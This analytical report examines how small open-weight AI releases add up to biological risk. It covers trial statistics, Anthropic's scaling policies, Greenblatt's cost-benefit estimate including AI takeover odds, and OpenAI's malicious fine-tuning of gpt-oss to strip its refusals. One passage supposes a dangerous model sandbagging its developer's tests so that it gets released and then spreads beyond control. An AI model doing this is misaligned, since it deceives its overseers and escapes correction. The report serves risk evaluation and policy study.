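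Trials would detect a few of the increases by chance. If the range is a conventional 95% confidence interval, about one trial in five would overestimate the effect by enough to make it look significant. All ten releases could pass, but more likely, two would attract attention and the other eight would add 24 points between them.

Larger trials could detect smaller increases, but they quickly become impractical. With success rates of around 20%, a trial needs about 500 people in each group to measure the difference between groups to within 5 percentage points, and nearly 1,400 in each to measure it to within 3. Detecting an increase half as large takes four times as many people. When releases are smaller and more frequent, the added risk from each one is therefore harder to detect, and each is also easier to approve.

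Raman and colleagues suggest two tests a developer could apply to an uncertain result. The easier one requires the average estimate to be below the threshold, and the stricter one requires the top of the confidence interval to be below it. With a threshold of 5 points, the typical trial above passes the easier test because its average estimate is 3, but fails the stricter one because its interval reaches 8. The researchers think an interval that overlaps the threshold should lead to a larger trial.

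The stricter test puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, which seems right for a release that nobody can reverse. However, it would not stop small increases from adding up. Ten developers in a row could each run a large enough trial to prove that their model added only 3 points over the last one, even though the ten models together added 30.

Changing the baseline makes the increase much easier to detect than changing the sample size does. If the developer of the tenth model compares it with the original tools, a trial of the same size gives an increase of about 30 points, give or take 5, which is clearly more than noise. The increase would probably have become detectable by the second model, when the true total was 6 points. Raman and colleagues define a "substantial" increase as one that is more than detectable. By that definition, the ten models would together produce a very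 substantial increase, even though no single step was likely to count as one.

Even the ten original trials are enough to show the trend if the developers publish their estimates. If the errors are independent, the ten results add up to an increase of about 30 points, give or take 16, which is clearly above zero. This total cannot be calculated if developers report only that each effect was "not significant". The trials would also have to use comparable participants and tasks, and developers have not agreed on either.

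### When the total stays small

The formula R₀ + nε gives the maximum, which the risk reaches only if every release uses up its whole tolerance. The risk won't necessarily get that high, though critics sometimes write as though it must.

Many releases add almost nothing. Tse and colleagues say that an open model which only reproduces capabilities that are already cheap and accessible has a minimal net effect on risk. If fifty companies publish near-copies of the same model, n is fifty but most of the steps are close to zero. The number of open models on a website is therefore a poor measure of cumulative risk. A better measure is how many of them let someone do something they could not do before, or let many more people do it.

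Williams and colleagues note that biosecurity researchers occasionally reason that if several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add relatively little risk, though the same is not true of work on a new pathogen. Whether this reasoning is sound depends on the danger. If the worry is that knowledge of the virus will spread, another laboratory may change very little. If the worry is an accidental leak, the new laboratory adds its own chance of one, and two laboratories with a 1% chance each have almost a 2% chance of at least one leak between them. Misuse of open models is closer to the first case, because a misuser with one good model gains little from an identical one. This supports applying the same reasoning to open models, but Williams and colleagues also stress that this kind of virus research is subject to stringent oversight, while AI development is not.

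A critic therefore needs evidence that the steps are larger than zero. The first *International AI Safety Report* found in 2025 that most research on open models did not evaluate their marginal risk. This leaves both critics and defenders unable to show whether the steps are large or negligible.

Obstacles that AI does not affect can also limit the total increase. In the earlier example of a two-stage attack, a person without AI had a 50% chance of succeeding at the planning and a 10% chance at the laboratory work. If language models improve only the planning, even perfect advice can raise the overall chance from 5% to no more than 10%. If each new model multiplied the chance of success at planning by 1.1, that chance would be close to 100% after seven releases, and later models could add almost nothing. The exponential growth in the table would then be a serious overestimate. But the limit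 would rise if a later model helped with the laboratory work. Raising the chance of success there from 10% to 20% would double the limit to 20%, and a person who already had perfect planning advice would benefit immediately.

Risk can fall between releases too, as defences improve. The first *International AI Safety Report* makes this point when it tells policymakers to keep reassessing the risks of open models, which better defences built with AI may reduce. The formula then needs another term, with dₖ for the reduction in risk that takes place before release number k:

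Rₙ = R₀ + (m₁ + … + mₙ) − (d₁ + … + dₙ)

If each of twelve releases raises the risk by 10% and better defences cut it by 10% before the next, the final risk is about 11% lower than at the start. If defences cut it by only 5% each time, the final risk is about 70% higher. The outcome depends on whether releases raise the risk faster than defences reduce it. Tse and colleagues put their threshold at the point where the danger outpaces what society can absorb.

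Defenders cannot assume that reductions in risk will keep pace with the increases. Better screening of DNA orders and faster vaccine programmes need money and political agreement, which the release of a new model does not provide. A moving baseline measures only what each model adds and leaves out changes between releases, so it cannot show whether defences are keeping pace. A fixed baseline would include improvements in both defences and models, so it would show if the world were becoming safer.

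### When developers' risks overlap

Critics must also avoid counting the same danger several times. Suppose each of ten models alone had a 10% chance of giving some group the help it needs. Adding these figures would suggest that the group is certain to succeed, but if the chances are independent, the probability that at least one model is good enough is about 65%. The models may also share the same gaps, because developers use similar methods and training data. If all ten would succeed or fail together, the probability is still 10%.

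The sum in the derivation does not contain this error, because each mₖ includes only what model k adds to the earlier ones. In the independent case, the first model adds 10 points, the second adds 9, and the tenth adds less than 4. But multiplying one developer's stand-alone risk by the number of developers would be wrong.

When the risks are large, overlap exposes a weakness in the defenders' test, even though it also makes the later steps smaller, which seems to help their case. If three developers each have an independent 60% chance of publishing a model that makes a certain kind of attack possible, the chance that at least one does so is 94%. If any one developer dropped out, the chance would still be 84%. Each can therefore correctly say that its participation adds only 10 points. The three contributions add up to 29 points after rounding, so the other 65 points do not appear in any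 developer's estimate of marginal risk.

The discrepancy almost disappears when the risks are small. If each developer's chance is 1%, the total is 2.97% and the three separate contributions add up to 2.94%. The marginal test therefore misses most of the danger only when each developer poses a large risk. In the example with the 60% chances, one company holding back would lower the risk by 10 points, while an agreement among all three to hold back would remove the entire 94.

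## The case for a fixed limit and the case for weighing total harm against benefit

Some critics don't think the risk added by one release should decide whether a developer may publish a model. One group would set a fixed limit on an open model's capabilities and keep it however many capable models are already public. Another would weigh all the harms and benefits of open release, including those unrelated to biology.

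### Anthropic's 2023 baseline

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) is an example of a fixed limit, although Anthropic keeps its models' weights private. Under the policy, a model crossed the first biological threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon and use it. Anthropic compared what attackers could achieve with full access to the model and with only the online resources of 2023. It assumed that the attackers had money and up to a year, but no specialist knowledge at the start.

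Anthropic explained in a footnote that it wanted to know how much risk the current generations of models were creating relative to the world of 2023, which is a measure of cumulative risk.

Anthropic made this comparison before accounting for any safeguards. Its testers used versions of the model without trained refusals, assuming that attackers might find a jailbreak or steal the weights. Someone misusing an open model would be in much the same position. Anthropic promised to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it.

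The testing schedule also gave some protection against small increases adding up. Anthropic ran a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully assessed. It defined this as a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better training methods, or six months of accumulated improvements in how people use and adapt a model. Because Anthropic compared each model with the last one fully tested, not the last one released, small improvements counted together, and three successive 1.6-fold rises in effective compute would have triggered a test.

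Anthropic used a less rigid baseline to judge its safeguards. It had to show that attackers were highly unlikely to keep extracting information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe "relative to other available tools", with no date fixed for which tools counted. As public models improve, a leak through the safeguards adds less to what attackers already have, so the same safeguards become easier to justify.

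Even so, Anthropic noted that the tests might be "difficult or impossible" to pass once a developer had released the weights, because users could probably strip the safeguards. The policy also required Anthropic to protect the weights of any model above the threshold against theft by criminals and terrorists, which makes no sense for weights that anyone can download. A developer of open models that adopted these rules would in practice have to withhold any such model.

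Anthropic admitted that it was uncertain how to choose the threshold, and it kept its list of worrying capabilities confidential, so outsiders could not check where the threshold was. It also conceded that the comparison with 2023 was hard to make. Researchers cannot easily give a control group the internet as it was in 2023, or find volunteers who have learned nothing from chatbots since.

### What the 2026 rewrite changed

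According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, dropped the commitment to reduce its own models' absolute risk to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. The company argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of development and the world could end up less safe. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

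The same rewrite removed most of the 2023 baseline. The threshold for helping people with basic training kept nearly the same wording but lost the comparison with 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, mentions 2023 only in a footnote to a different threshold, for novel weapons. A model crosses that threshold if it lets a well-funded team do what would "otherwise" require one of a few hundred leading specialists. The footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of "otherwise." The policy states no baseline for people with basic training, so a reader cannot tell whether "significantly help" means more than the tools of 2023 or more than the best open model of today.

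Anthropic replaced the old commitment with a requirement to explain its decisions. Every three to six months it publishes a report on the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, in which it must also explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. It has promised to admit when the remaining risk is significant, even if its own share is small. If it relies on a marginal argument while the industry's total risk is high, it must compare its models with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it did to push for regulation. When the marginal argument plays a major role in a decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that oversees parts of the policy, must approve.

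This takes total risk into account, but no level of total risk requires Anthropic to stop, except in a few situations that depend on what competitors do. Its policy has moved from a fixed limit towards weighing harm against benefit.

### Keeping expert skills from spreading

Governments could impose a limit that a single company cannot sustain. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare advanced AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies, which states exploit but also keep away from terrorists. They warn that if AI systems with the skills of a capable virologist became widespread, rogue actors could cause a catastrophe much more easily. Even rival powers share an interest in preventing this.

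Hendrycks and colleagues propose controls at three points. States would track advanced AI chips, as they track fissile material. They would make sure developers protect the weights of the most advanced models from theft. They would also encourage AI companies to detect and block malicious requests, as DNA suppliers screen orders for known pathogens.

Publishing the weights of a model with expert-level skill in virology would defeat two of these controls. Nobody would need to steal the weights, and the company could not block requests that it never sees. Only the control on chips would remain, and it would do little if the model ran on ordinary hardware. The comparison with uranium also understates the problem in one respect, because anyone with one copy of a model can make as many more as they like, while a lost stock of uranium stays the same size.

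On this argument, the limit depends on what a model can do, so it doesn't change when another developer publishes a similar model. It therefore prevents the gradual accumulation of risk that a limit on each release allows. But the argument assumes that an attacker can turn a model's expert knowledge into practical ability, and the limit requires cooperation between states that are competing to build the same systems.

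### Amodei's response to the July letter

Dario Amodei came close to this position in his reply to the July 2026 letter, though he rejected a ban. The dispute followed the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Some officials were considering measures against Chinese models.

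In the reply, published by Anthropic, Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States, a risk that hardly depends on whether the weights are published. His second was misuse for biological or cyber attacks, where he thought open models could carry a higher risk than closed ones because their developers give up control over them. He also argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not help, since an attacker is unlikely to be a legitimate American business.

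Amodei wants mandatory tests for biological, cyber and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The industry proposals he praised would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He accepted that the tests would have to be global to work, and thought China might cooperate against biological weapons to protect itself.

He disagreed most sharply with the letter over whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Producing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case, he said, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines. But he presented this as a concern that tests should resolve, and he mentioned research by Anthropic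 and the company AE Studio on training methods that might make open models safer.

The proposal does not specify which test result should prevent a release. Testers can measure how much a model helps a novice, but someone still has to choose the baseline and decide how much help is too much. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post from August 2026, finds Amodei's statement ambiguous for a similar reason. Amodei supports open models that lack dangerous capabilities, but the industry expects open models to be dangerously good at hacking within a year. Requiring models to be harmless could therefore amount to an undeclared ban on the strongest open models.

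Anthropic also sells access to closed models, so it would gain commercially from limits on open ones. Amodei denied that this was his aim, and the tests he proposed would apply to Anthropic too. In another reply, the programmer antirez argued that open weights are the mildest of AI's risks. He expects the first serious incident to happen inside a leading laboratory, while its staff or a few outsiders are testing a new model. He may be right about accidents, but this is a weak answer to concerns about deliberate misuse.

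### Objections to a limit that stays put

The Frontier Model Forum objects that a standard fixed in, say, 2023 could put a developer at a disadvantage if its competitors still use weaker safeguards. In June 2025, it doubted that companies could sustain such a standard without industry-wide or international rules. Anthropic abandoned its unilateral commitment eight months later, citing much the same reason.

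This is a serious objection to one company binding itself alone, but it is much weaker against a limit that binds every developer, because none would then fall behind competitors by obeying it. Defenders of fixed limits therefore need a regulator or an agreement, and they currently have neither for open weights.

The Forum also points out that threats change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose 10 in 100 novices could complete a laboratory exercise in 2023. Because of cheaper equipment and better kits, 16 could now succeed without AI, and a new model raises the number to 24. The increase since 2023 is 14, but the model accounts for only 8 of it. A developer could fairly object if a regulator attributed the other 6 to its model.

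A trial can separate the two effects by giving both groups today's equipment and only one of them the model. Deciding what to do about the limit is harder. A limit chosen in 2023 may be too loose if more people can now succeed without AI, because the world can then tolerate less additional help, or too strict if vaccines and DNA screening have improved. A government could keep 2023 as the baseline, so that the total increase stays visible, and revise the limit by public decision when there is evidence that defences have changed.

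### Greenblatt's estimate of the deaths

A fixed limit rules out some releases whatever their benefits. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried in 2025 to measure the harms and benefits on the same scale. He considered open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, which is roughly the capability level at which Anthropic's policy called for stronger protections.

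Greenblatt estimated that releasing such models would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. This is an average over possible outcomes, with no deaths in most years and millions in a very few. He compared a world that has these open models with one where nobody releases any and closed models have good safeguards. His figure therefore covers the whole class of models, and it would be a mistake to count it again for each new release.

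Most of the expected deaths in Greenblatt's estimate come from a small chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, which he takes to have killed around 30 million people. He thought the models would raise the annual chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the increase would have to be about 0.33 points, or the rest would have to come from smaller attacks and from pandemics worse than COVID-19. He stressed that the estimate was very uncertain and depended heavily on how many bioterrorists are at least slightly competent.

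He valued each death at $1 million to $10 million to include the wider economic damage of a pandemic, which gives a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. For ordinary economic benefits to justify that cost, open weights would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1% compared with offering the same model in closed form. He doubted they would, and if nothing else were at stake, he would have judged the releases harmful.

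### The benefits that reverse the result

The danger that future AI systems could escape human control changed Greenblatt's answer. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity. Open weights could reduce this danger by letting safety researchers outside the AI companies retrain a model as they like, study versions that never refuse requests, and examine its internal workings. He also thought open models make the public more aware of what AI can do, which might lead to better preparation.

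Greenblatt gave these benefits so much weight because even a tiny reduction in roughly 1.6 billion expected deaths (20 per cent of about 8 billion people) would offset a large toll from biological attacks. The deaths and costs in the third row of the table are his, and the other figures follow from his assumptions.

| Increase in the annual chance of a COVID-scale pandemic | Expected deaths per year | Cost per year | Reduction in expected AI deaths that would offset one year |
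|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | 3,000 | $3–30 billion | 1 in 530,000 |
| 0.1 points | 30,000 | $30–300 billion | 1 in 53,000 |
| 0.33 points | 100,000 | $100 billion–1 trillion | 1 in 16,000 |
| 1 point | 300,000 | $300 billion–3 trillion | 1 in 5,300 |

Greenblatt concluded that open models at this level probably do more good than harm. He still would not campaign for their release, because the loss of life would be high and the benefit is uncertain. He thought a company that published such a model would be acting aggressively and unilaterally unless a legitimate and impartial body had made the decision. But he advised people whose main concern is AI takeover not to campaign against these releases, since they would be starting a damaging political fight over releases that probably help them.

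He thought companies that publish such models should at least remove virology from the training data, test the models properly and press for better screening of DNA orders. He also wanted these companies to keep to their safety policies or argue honestly in public for weakening them.

Greenblatt's conclusion does not extend to every future model. He expected open release to become harmful once models could speed up AI research by about half, or copy themselves and operate without human help. He also thought the biological danger would be much greater once models could significantly speed up weapons research. So he also arrives at limits, but they are higher than Anthropic's and come from weighing harms against benefits.

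### Where the calculation could go wrong

In the table, the required reduction stays very small even when the number of deaths is multiplied by ten. The result depends much more on how likely a takeover is. Someone who expects AI to kill 0.1% of humanity, rather than 20%, is weighing 8 million deaths. Ten years of attacks at Greenblatt's rate would kill 1 million people, so open weights would have to reduce the AI danger by an eighth to offset those deaths, which is a lot to expect from one kind of research access.

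The calculation depends even more on whether open weights reduce the danger at all. Greenblatt acknowledged that they could also help outsiders build more powerful AI, which he thought was probably bad. By his figures, if open release raised expected AI deaths by 1 in 16,000, it would double the harm of a year of biological attacks. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so whether the largest term in the calculation counts for or against open release is a matter of judgement, and Greenblatt did not claim to have fully justified his.

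Some of the benefits might also be available without releasing weights. Greenblatt wrote that open weights would be much less valuable if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. There would then be much less justification for accepting the deaths that open weights cause.

One commenter thought he had overestimated the benefit to research, because safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could keep most of the research benefit by publishing small models and withholding the largest. Small models will become dangerous later than large ones, and removing biology from their training data is less of a drawback because customers expect less of them. In reply, someone predicted that large open models would become more useful as research tools improved, but saw a substantial chance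 that further open releases would hardly help, leaving almost no benefit to weigh against the deaths.

Other readers disputed the estimate of deaths. One asked why the added chance of a pandemic was as low as 0.1%. Another recalled a contest in which the security expert Bruce Schneier invited ideas for doing great damage with few resources. People submitted plenty, but terrorists have rarely tried anything of the kind, which suggests that few of them want to kill as many people as possible. Greenblatt agreed that this lowers the risk substantially, but answered that a handful of slightly competent attempts would be enough for probabilities as low as his, and that one well-publicised attack could inspire imitators, as mass shootings have.

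Open release could also contribute to the AI takeover it is supposed to help prevent. A dangerous model might deliberately perform badly in its developer's tests so that the developer believes it is safe and publishes it. The model could then spread beyond anyone's control.

### Whether there would be a warning

Astral Codex Ten reaches a similar political conclusion for different reasons. The blogger expects open weights to prove unsustainable but would not spend political capital on banning them now. He argues that most bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median attack by a non-state group on Wikipedia's list killed no one. He expects AI to make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so that somebody will kill two people with AI's help where they would once have killed one, and governments will then act.

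The blogger also gives the best counterargument, which is that attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that none may occur after models double an attacker's effectiveness but before they multiply it a thousandfold. If attempts happen once every two years on average and that period lasts one year, there is about a 60% chance that it passes without an attempt. The blogger replies that AI would probably make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking would alarm governments in any case.

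A warning is also less useful for open models than for closed ones. A government alarmed by a small attack can forbid further releases, but it cannot withdraw the models people have already downloaded. The strongest of these might be far more capable than the one the attacker used.

Better evidence would narrow these disagreements. Everyone needs to know how much a model can do with its safeguards removed, and whether a developer can find that out before release. Test scores support a limit on expert-level virology only if they predict what a novice can do in a laboratory. How much the choice between a fixed and a moving baseline matters depends on how far open models have advanced beyond the tools of 2023. Greenblatt's estimate of deaths depends on how many people would attempt an attack and what would still stop them, and his conclusion depends on whether safety researchers need open weights.

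## How OpenAI estimated the biological risk of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to turn the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, into a dangerous biology assistant. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes their methods and results. OpenAI also published a model card and let an outside reviewer write about its own role in the process, which makes this the most fully documented test of how much risk an open-weight release adds.

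OpenAI concluded, probably correctly, that gpt-oss added little to what people could already download. But the baseline for that comparison rose while OpenAI was still testing, and OpenAI has not published the scores at which a model would cross its fixed threshold.

### Why testing the released model is not enough

Developers of open models have often estimated harm by reporting how reliably a model refuses unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that this measures only the published version, which a determined misuser can train further. In their tests on written questions about making a biological weapon, the released gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it to stop refusing, it scored far above the estimated expert score of 20%.

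Someone who wants to misuse an open model could change it in two ways. The simpler way is to remove its refusals. OpenAI did this without much difficulty, and the resulting model refused almost no unsafe requests and did as well as before on general science questions. The more ambitious way is to train the model further in a dangerous field. A model can also gain dangerous abilities by accident, because training that improves it at ordinary biology may also improve it at harmful biology.

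Worst-case fine-tuning, which OpenAI calls malicious fine-tuning, means doing both before release and testing the result. OpenAI first tried the method on o4-mini, one of its closed models. For gpt-oss, it combined extra biology training with practice searching the web, which had raised biology scores in its earlier work. OpenAI did not release the modified model.

### The misuser OpenAI assumed

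OpenAI imagined a technically skilled misuser with good training software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This misuser lacked only the ability to build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

A seven-figure budget is generous. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, training the larger model took 2.1 million hours of chip time, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. The budget might cover that, so the misuser differs from OpenAI mostly in expertise.

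Novices can download a model that a skilled team has already modified. Imagining such a capable misuser is therefore relevant to OpenAI's "High" level in biology, which is about giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

The argument from worst-case fine-tuning has two steps:

best a misuser can achieve ≤ best OpenAI could achieve < High threshold

OpenAI tested the second step but assumed the first. The assumption is reasonable, since few people who would misuse the model have OpenAI's staff or methods, but Wallace and colleagues list several reasons it could be wrong. They trained the model on a small, incomplete set of specialist data and gave it only simple tools. OpenAI had also filtered some hazardous material out of the original training data, and someone misusing the model might add that material back.

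The experiment shows that a misuser could get at least as far as OpenAI did, but not that nobody could get further. OpenAI looked for easy improvements. For instance, it asked the model the same question many times and took the most common answer, but this did not help on the one biology test where the researchers report trying it.

The assumption also gets weaker over time, because training methods improve and computing gets cheaper while the published weights stay available. Outside reviewers asked OpenAI to state what money and skills it assumed a misuser would have. OpenAI did so for the present but put off estimating future costs.

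The scenario also left out some present-day cases. OpenAI had not asked its reviewers to consider whether someone with more resources than its imagined misuser could make the model dangerous. In its account of the review, METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss and publishes the new weights.

### What the biology tests measure

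OpenAI relied mainly on four tests of its own, and SecureBio ran others. The table describes those four and the best known of SecureBio's. "80th percentile" means the score of an expert who did better than 80% of the experts tested.

| Test | What it asks | How experts did |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form threat questions | Written answers on all five of OpenAI's stages, from ideation to release | About 20% (estimate) |
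| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple-choice questions that are obscure to anyone without experience in the field | 63% at the 80th percentile; 80% for the experts' most common answers |
| ProtocolQA | What went wrong in a published laboratory procedure, given the failed result | 42% median; 54% on a stricter measure |
| TroubleshootingBench | The same task, with unpublished procedures that scientists had used themselves | 36.4% at the 80th percentile |
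| Virology Capabilities Test (SecureBio) | Troubleshooting of virology experiments, with several correct options possible | About 22% on average |

Of OpenAI's four tests, only the long-form questions openly concern weapons, and they are the only ones gpt-oss often refused. The other three mostly use harmless tasks to measure skills an attacker would need. This makes them safer to use, but a good score doesn't show how a model would handle a malicious project from beginning to end.

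ProtocolQA has 108 questions, which OpenAI changed from multiple choice to short written answers so that the model could not guess. Because the procedures are public, a model might have seen them in training or might find the solutions online. OpenAI blocked certain websites and checked the model's searches for cheating.

OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench to avoid this problem. Scientists with doctorates wrote down procedures from their own laboratory work, altered any that came from publications, and described what would happen if someone did a step badly. The company kept 52 procedures and gave 12 other experts one question on each. Of the four tests, this one comes closest to measuring practical laboratory knowledge, though it is still a written test.

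The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, many of which include laboratory images. Since gpt-oss cannot process images, Wallace and colleagues compared all the models on the 101 questions that don't require them. The expert average of 22% comes from the original test with its images, so it is only a rough guide to how experts would do on those 101. An older version of the test, which the model card also covers, had 350 questions and a human average of 40%. A claim that a model "beats the experts" at virology is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version of the test it took.

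### How gpt-oss compared with other models

Wallace and colleagues present most scores as bar charts. An unofficial summary, Papernotes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, gives values that appear to come from those charts. The values are approximate but mostly fit the researchers' own description. DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking were leading Chinese open-weight models at the time. o3 was one of OpenAI's closed models, tested here without its refusals.

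| Test (score in %) | gpt-oss as released | gpt-oss fine-tuned | R1-0528 | Kimi K2 | Qwen3 Thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form threat questions | 0 | 71.5 | 74.4 | 66.6 | 76.8 | 72.0 |
| Tacit knowledge | 68.0 | 75.7 | 68.7 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 76.9 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 | 15.4 | 22.1 | 39.2 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 25.7 | 18.4 | 18.3 | 16.7 | 32.2 |

The tacit knowledge entry conflicts with the study. Wallace and colleagues write that the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3, whereas Papernotes puts o3 about a point ahead. The model card also ranks o3 first, but OpenAI tested the final release for the card and a slightly earlier version for the study. A one-point difference in either direction matters little.

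On the long-form questions, every model scored several times the expert estimate once it stopped refusing to answer. The fine-tuned gpt-oss matched the other open models on these questions, within the margin of error. It scored about the same as Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly higher than R1-0528 on ProtocolQA. No model reached the experts' level on either troubleshooting test.

gpt-oss had its clearest lead over the open models on TroubleshootingBench. By the approximate figures, the fine-tuned version answered about 26% of questions correctly and the best rival about 18%. Even the released version beat the rivals by a statistically significant margin. The lead amounts to only about four questions out of 52. Still, a gain in laboratory skills may matter more than one in planning, and a summary that averages the four tests would hide it.

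SecureBio's automated tests covered virology, general laboratory methods, knowledge of particular pathogens, and questions that only a few specialists could answer. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with web search. For the R1 comparison, OpenAI used Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search product that it believed was built on DeepSeek's R1, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the search tools.

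SecureBio also had specialists test the models by hand. Based on all of SecureBio's work, the model card ranks gpt-oss generally above R1-0528 but below o3 in reliability and depth. gpt-oss looked better on the automated tests alone.

### Whether the scores show a minimal marginal risk

Wallace and colleagues infer from these results that gpt-oss poses "minimal marginal risk" compared with existing open models. They acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. They gave gpt-oss extra training and web search, but gave the three other models neither and used jailbreaks to get around those models' refusals.

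This unevenness probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was. If Kimi K2 had gained as much on tacit knowledge as gpt-oss did, nearly 8 points, it would have scored about 82%, higher than both gpt-oss and the experts' most common answers. Nobody ran that experiment, and a model that already scores high may have less room to improve. But a fairer comparison would probably have shown a smaller gap, which supports OpenAI's conclusion about marginal risk.

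If the same omission made the rivals' scores too low, the open models already available were more dangerous than OpenAI measured. Its assessment could then have overestimated the risk that gpt-oss added while underestimating the cumulative risk from open models.

OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the work, after SecureBio had finished its tests, so OpenAI compared them with gpt-oss only on its own tests. The model card cites these two models as the reason gpt-oss does not significantly advance the state of the art.

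The moving baseline rose during a single assessment. If OpenAI had finished a little earlier, it would have had to justify releasing a model that generally beat the best open alternative on SecureBio's tests. A few weeks later, it could point to two new competitors, although gpt-oss was no safer than before.

OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than in its earlier releases because, according to Wallace and colleagues, there is no meaningful way to intervene after a model is published. Raman and colleagues drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same fact when they warned against comparing each open release with the last. OpenAI's reasoning makes sense for deciding whether one release changes anything, but the fact that releases can't be reversed is a reason to worry about their combined risk.

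The OpenAI researchers accept this and caution that their results are noisy. They say developers should also consider absolute risk, because a series of releases could gradually reach a high or critical level without any obvious jump. Critics make the same argument about small increases, although the study finds one such increase acceptable.

Test scores also leave out how easily people can use a model. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, which makes it more accessible than a rival that needs more hardware. But its errors make it less useful. In a test of short factual questions without web search, it answered 78% wrongly. One critic, commenting online soon after the release, argued that OpenAI had tuned the model to do well on standard tests and that it was too weak elsewhere to pose a serious risk.

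### Whether o3 was the right yardstick

OpenAI's second safeguard against cumulative risk was a threshold that stays the same when competitors catch up. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach that threshold.

OpenAI's case that the fine-tuned gpt-oss is below High depends largely on a comparison with o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, so a weaker model should be too. This reasoning is valid if OpenAI classified o3 correctly and the tests rank models in the right order. But the fine-tuned gpt-oss was level with o3 on SecureBio's automated tests and roughly level on two of OpenAI's four tests. It was clearly weaker only at troubleshooting.

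METR describes o3 as close to OpenAI's High threshold and notes that it had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. By the time gpt-oss came out, OpenAI was already treating the newer ChatGPT agent as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues mention this but do not include ChatGPT agent in their biology comparisons. Its scores would have shown whether gpt-oss was far below a model that OpenAI treated as High or only a few points behind.

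The choice of expert baseline matters just as much. On ProtocolQA, o3 scored about 39%, roughly 3 points below the median expert and 15 points below the stricter baseline of 54%. On tacit knowledge, every model passed the 63% baseline and none reached 80%. Without knowing which baseline OpenAI uses, an outsider cannot tell how far the models were from it.

### Halving the biology data

OpenAI had also tried from the start to make gpt-oss weaker at biology, by filtering hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halving the amount drawn from several biology datasets. To see whether the halving had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which is about equally good at general tasks but was trained on the full amount. They expected o4-mini to do better at biology, but it did not, even after they had trained both models to stop refusing requests.

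The result suggests that a modest cut in training data may not make a model safer. Removing more data might still work, since half of a very large collection may be enough to learn the subject. The two models also differed in other ways, so this was not a controlled experiment. A proper test would train the same model twice and change only the data.

Wallace and colleagues find this result somewhat reassuring, because if halving the data did little harm to the model's performance on biology, a misuser might gain little by adding more. But they also warn that restoring the filtered material could improve the model further. Both may be true, because adding ordinary biology data is different from restoring the specific documents OpenAI removed.

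### What the outside reviewers asked for

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise its method before the release. They made 22 recommendations and called 12 of them urgent. OpenAI adopted 11, including nine of the urgent ones.

The review led OpenAI to correct an earlier version of ProtocolQA, which had overestimated the models' performance, and to test every model again. OpenAI also added training on finding errors in laboratory procedures, where the model was weakest. This made the worst-case estimate more credible, because a model may fail at a task only because it hasn't practised it.

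OpenAI turned down three urgent recommendations. One was to give the model more attempts at every test task and select the best attempt. OpenAI had partly tried this and expected little further improvement from doing more.

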